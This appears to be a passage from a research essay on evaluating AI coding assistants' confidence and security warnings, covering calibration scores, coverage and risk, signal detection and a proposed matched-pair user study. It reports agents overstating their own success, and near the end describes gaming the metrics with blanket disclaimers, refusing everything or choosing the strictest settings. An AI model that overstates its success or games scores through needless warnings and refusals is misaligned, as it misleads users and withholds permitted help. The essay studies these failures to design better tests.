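Lower scores are better. A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and B scores about 0.091. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the score rewards both calibration and separating easy cases from hard ones. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing the score with that of a "lazy" forecast that always states the average, as A does. B's score is (0.16 − 0.091) / 0.16, or 43%, better than the lazy forecast's.

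Neither score shows what happens when people act on the confidence. For that, researchers measure how many requests go through without a check, called coverage, and how many of those go wrong, called risk:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers used unchecked}}{\text{all requests}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{dangerous answers used unchecked}}{\text{answers used unchecked}}$$

If users check whatever B warns about, B's coverage is 76% and its risk is 4 in 76, or 5.3%. Checking 24 of A's answers at random would also give a coverage of 76%, but the risk would still be 20%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to decide.

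Coverage and risk should be reported together because either can look good on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers and the second far more right ones, but neither fact shows which model is better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage.

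### How well calibrated current models are

The most direct evidence on security comes from older or smaller models. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* had three models write Python code for 100 tasks from SALLM, a benchmark that tests code by attacking it, and then estimate the chance that the code was secure. Calibration error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Other tables in the paper give lower errors for what seems to be the same experiment (0.41, 0.24 and 0.16), so the size of the error is uncertain.

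The researchers also report "false trust", the share of all outputs that were insecure although the model was at least 80% confident. It was 34% for GPT-4o-mini. In their discussion they treat this as the chance that a high-confidence output is insecure, but that chance must be much higher. Only about 14% of the model's outputs were secure, so even if it was highly confident in every one of those, the insecure share of its high-confidence outputs was at least

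$$\frac{34}{34 + 14} \approx 71\%$$

With the paper's lower figure for false trust, 17%, the minimum is 55%.

These numbers include code that doesn't run, which the researchers counted as insecure. After they removed it, the calibration errors fell to between 0.15 and 0.29. That is still poor, but it is a fairer estimate of what users face.

Newer agents are also overconfident about whether their work succeeds. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted success 73% of the time when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

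Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell about as much on good solutions as on bad ones, so the model got no better at telling them apart. Rescaling its original estimates with a formula would have cut its calibration error to 0.01, but also wouldn't have helped it distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad solutions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

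Command-line tasks are closer to setting up a server. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on such tasks, some of which involved configuring systems. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On a task about login tokens, one small model predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

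The latest models err in different directions. According to *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on a coding benchmark by an average of 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, often by more than 10 points. However, on one project that had gone badly, two models guessed scores of around 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Only one of these studies concerns configurations alone. In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) trained a small Llama model to write commands for a network switch and asked it for each command up to 30 times. They treated agreement among the answers as confidence, although agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. With 30 answers, calibration error was 0.56 to 0.59, but it fell to about 0.27 when the model also received a template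 of the right command.

The signal was still useful for choosing what to check. When the researchers set aside the least consistent commands first, the average risk across all levels of coverage was 26% to 45% lower than with a random order. Uncertainty about particular words also gave some indication of what was wrong. Uncertainty about a value, such as a port name, often meant the request had left it out, so an assistant could ask for it. The study counted a command as right only if it matched a reference exactly, which tests accuracy rather than security.

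An assistant with these weaknesses could use its confidence estimates to decide which configurations to test first, instead of showing them to a non-expert.

### Warnings as a detection problem

An assistant can miss a dangerous configuration or warn about a harmless one, so measuring its caution takes two scores. The hit rate is the share of dangerous configurations that get a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. B warned about 16 of the 20 dangerous configurations, a hit rate of 80%, and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both of A's rates are 100%.

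Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, combines the two rates into measures of skill and willingness:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the assistant distinguishes dangerous configurations from harmless ones, and the criterion, *c*, measures its bias against warning. For B, *d′* is about 2.1 and *c* is about 0.2. An assistant that warned at random would have a *d′* of 0 however often it warned.

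Accuracy alone may not show whether a model uses a tool too rarely or too often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) at deciding when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

Instructions seem to affect how readily an assistant refuses more than how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models both kinds of request under different standing instructions. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering, but the effects on its ability to tell the requests apart were smaller and less consistent. The evidence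 is thin for the three frontier models, which were given only 28 to 30 requests each. If warnings work like refusals, telling an assistant to "warn about security risks" will also produce more warnings about harmless settings.

The forum test that Sajadi and colleagues ran can't show whether that happens, because all 300 of its questions contained insecure code. It measures hits but not false alarms. When the phrase "Address security vulnerabilities" led GPT-4 to mention more of the flaws, the model may have become better at detecting them or just more likely to report flaws in any code. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people who work with AI, points out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion.

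How often a warning is right also depends on how common dangerous configurations are. If B's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 89% of its warnings would be right in a test where half the configurations were dangerous, 67% where 20% were, and only 14% where 2% were. A test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous configurations could therefore make an assistant's warnings look far more reliable than its users would find them.

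### What the warnings save

Suppose that each danger that gets through costs 100, that a check costs 2 and always succeeds, and that users check only when they heed a warning. If *h* is the share of warnings they heed, the total cost is

$$100 \times (20 - h \times \text{dangers warned about}) + 2 \times h \times \text{warnings}$$

An assistant that never warned would cost 20 × 100 = 2,000. Suppose users heed 30% of A's constant warnings and 70% of B's rarer ones:

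| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 24 |
| Checks made | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 |
| Dangers caught | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 |
| Cost of missed dangers | 14 × 100 = 1,400 | 8.8 × 100 = 880 |
| Cost of checks | 30 × 2 = 60 | 16.8 × 2 = 33.6 |
| Total | 1,460 | about 914 |

B is clearly better here, although it never mentions four of the dangers. But this result depends on people heeding warnings less when they are frequent. If they heeded 70% of both assistants' warnings, A's total loss would be 740 and B's would still be 914. A's extra 76 warnings would then be worth having, because a check does much less harm than a missed danger. A does better than B once users heed more than about 60% of A's warnings.

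Users probably heed warnings less often as they get used to them, but the size of the drop is unknown. To establish which assistant protects people better, a study therefore has to observe what users do in response to warnings, as well as report hits and false alarms.

If the assistant can run the check itself, it no longer matters whether users heed its warnings. Checking all 100 configurations would cost 200, far less than either assistant's total.

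### Who decides what was dangerous

All of these scores assume that somebody knows which 20 configurations were dangerous. For GenIaC-SecBench, Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate a sample of the benchmark's scenarios independently, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

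A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The practitioners' kappa was 0.059 on whether a scenario posed a real security decision. They agreed more on whether a scenario was realistic (0.391) and whether it contained something made up (0.266).

The low kappa may exaggerate the experts' disagreement. They apparently rated security relevance from 1 to 5, and the usual form of Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. Even so, a benchmark can't safely use one expert's opinion as the answer key. An AI judge wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would have to validate it against the same experts.

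Scanners produce consistent results, but the flaws they report may not be exploitable. SALLM's approach of attacking the generated code is better because each attack either works or fails.

Whether a successful attack reveals a mistake still depends on what the owner wanted. Test designers can settle this by writing down the owner's intention in advance, in a brief that the user sees and the assistant doesn't. The assistant can learn the intention only by asking, as it would in real use. Experts may still disagree about how much harm a particular leak would do, so the designers should report how the results change under different estimates of that harm.

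### A test that ends with what users deploy

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "My app's list is empty. Please make the items appear." The user describes only what the app should do. In one version of the test, the list holds a bakery's cakes, and in the other it holds the bakery's customers and their addresses, which only the owner should see. The table is called "items" in both.

A rule that lets everyone read a table is safe when the table lists cakes, but dangerous when it holds customers' addresses. An assistant that always warned about this rule would raise a false alarm about the cakes, and one that never warned would leave the addresses exposed. A careful assistant would check the table's columns or ask who should be able to see it.

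Researchers should give the same pair to people with different levels of expertise, such as shop owners who have never configured a server, programmers without security training, and system administrators. Each participant would use the assistant to finish the task in a test account. A program would try to read the table as a stranger and as the owner, and record whether each attempt worked. Researchers should also ask participants how secure they think the result is, to measure overconfidence. Another group would use the same assistant with its warnings removed, to show how much the warnings matter.

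Parts of this test already exist:

| Part | Closest existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that describe function only | 15 of Shaw's 100 prompts; the forum questions of Sajadi and colleagues | A larger set written for configurations |
| Matched safe and dangerous versions | XSTest; the tool questions of Dong and colleagues | Pairs about security settings |
| Levels of expertise | The short and technical prompts in Deng and colleagues' tests; the six levels of ambiguity of Alsamarneh and Alhussein | Real users, not just different wording |
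| Attacks on the result | SALLM | Attacks on firewall, database and cloud settings |
| What users deploy | None of these benchmarks | All of it |

XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Gupta and Tanwisuth used, contains safe requests that sound dangerous and contrasting requests that are dangerous. Dong and colleagues use questions that are even better suited to a configuration test, because the situation changes while the knowledge required stays the same. They ask whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and then in a dangerously wet one. The models they tested could often tell whether an action would help or harm, but were no more willing to take a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. Calibrated caution also depends on the size of the risk, so a configuration test should include both small and large dangers.

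The experiments at Stanford and Waterloo observed what people submitted or set up, but they had at most a few dozen participants and no matched pairs. The proposed test would need far more people. With only 20 dangerous cases, a measured hit rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. AI models could play the users in early trials to keep the cost down, but a model playing a baker might not ignore warnings as often as a real baker does.

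### Scoring well without helping

An assistant's maker could improve most of these scores without making anyone safer. The easiest way is to put a security disclaimer under every answer, which guarantees a perfect hit rate in any test that counts every mention of security. Counting false alarms removes most of the benefit. The test should also count a warning as a hit only if it identifies the dangerous setting, as Sajadi and colleagues did, although an assistant could still score a hit by listing 20 possible problems under each answer and being right about one.

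Refusing every request is another way to avoid exposing databases, but it leaves the assistant with zero coverage. In Shaw's benchmark, a small model called phi3 had the fewest findings because it wrote hardly any usable infrastructure, yet it had the highest rate of findings of any model tested relative to how much it wrote. The bakery test would catch this, since the task fails if the owner still can't see the list.

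Asking a question every time looks more helpful, but it takes up the user's time, and the test should deduct points for that. An assistant could also choose the strictest setting every time, which would stop the bakery's website from showing its cakes. In the matched versions, this mistake loses as many points as exposing the addresses, unless the scoring penalises the leak more heavily, as it probably should.

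Calibration scores can also be misleading. The security calibration study calculated confidence as the share of a model's 20 attempts that passed the security tests. This brought calibration error close to zero, but only because the confidence came from those test results, which no user has. A fair test has to record the assistant's confidence before running any attack and use tasks that the assistant's maker hasn't seen.

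Participants should also be free to search the web or use another assistant. Someone whose assistant refuses to help, or buries the answer under warnings, may well get the dangerous rule elsewhere, and a test that stopped at the refusal would count that person as safe.
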